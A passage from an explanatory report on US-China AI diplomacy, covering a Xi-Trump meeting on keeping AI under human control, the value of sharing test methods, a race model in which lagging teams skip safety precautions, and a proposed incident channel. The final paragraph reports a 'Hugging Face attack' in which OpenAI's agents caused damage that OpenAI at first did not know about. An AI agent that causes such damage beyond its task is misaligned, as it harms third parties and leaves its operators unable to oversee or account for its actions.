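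Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that at the meeting, Xi Jinping called for China and the US to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The two governments had planned to hold another exchange under the dialogue in November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

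Sharing test methods could help both countries avoid accidents without revealing how advanced their models are. Revealing that might make accidents more likely. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build powerful AI and found that the danger can increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities. For example, a team that learns it is only slightly behind may skip safety precautions to catch up.

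The incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but only if the country responsible knew that its agents had caused the damage. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI did not know at first that its agents were responsible. The channel would also do little to reduce the rewards of getting ahead, which both governments still pursue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected.
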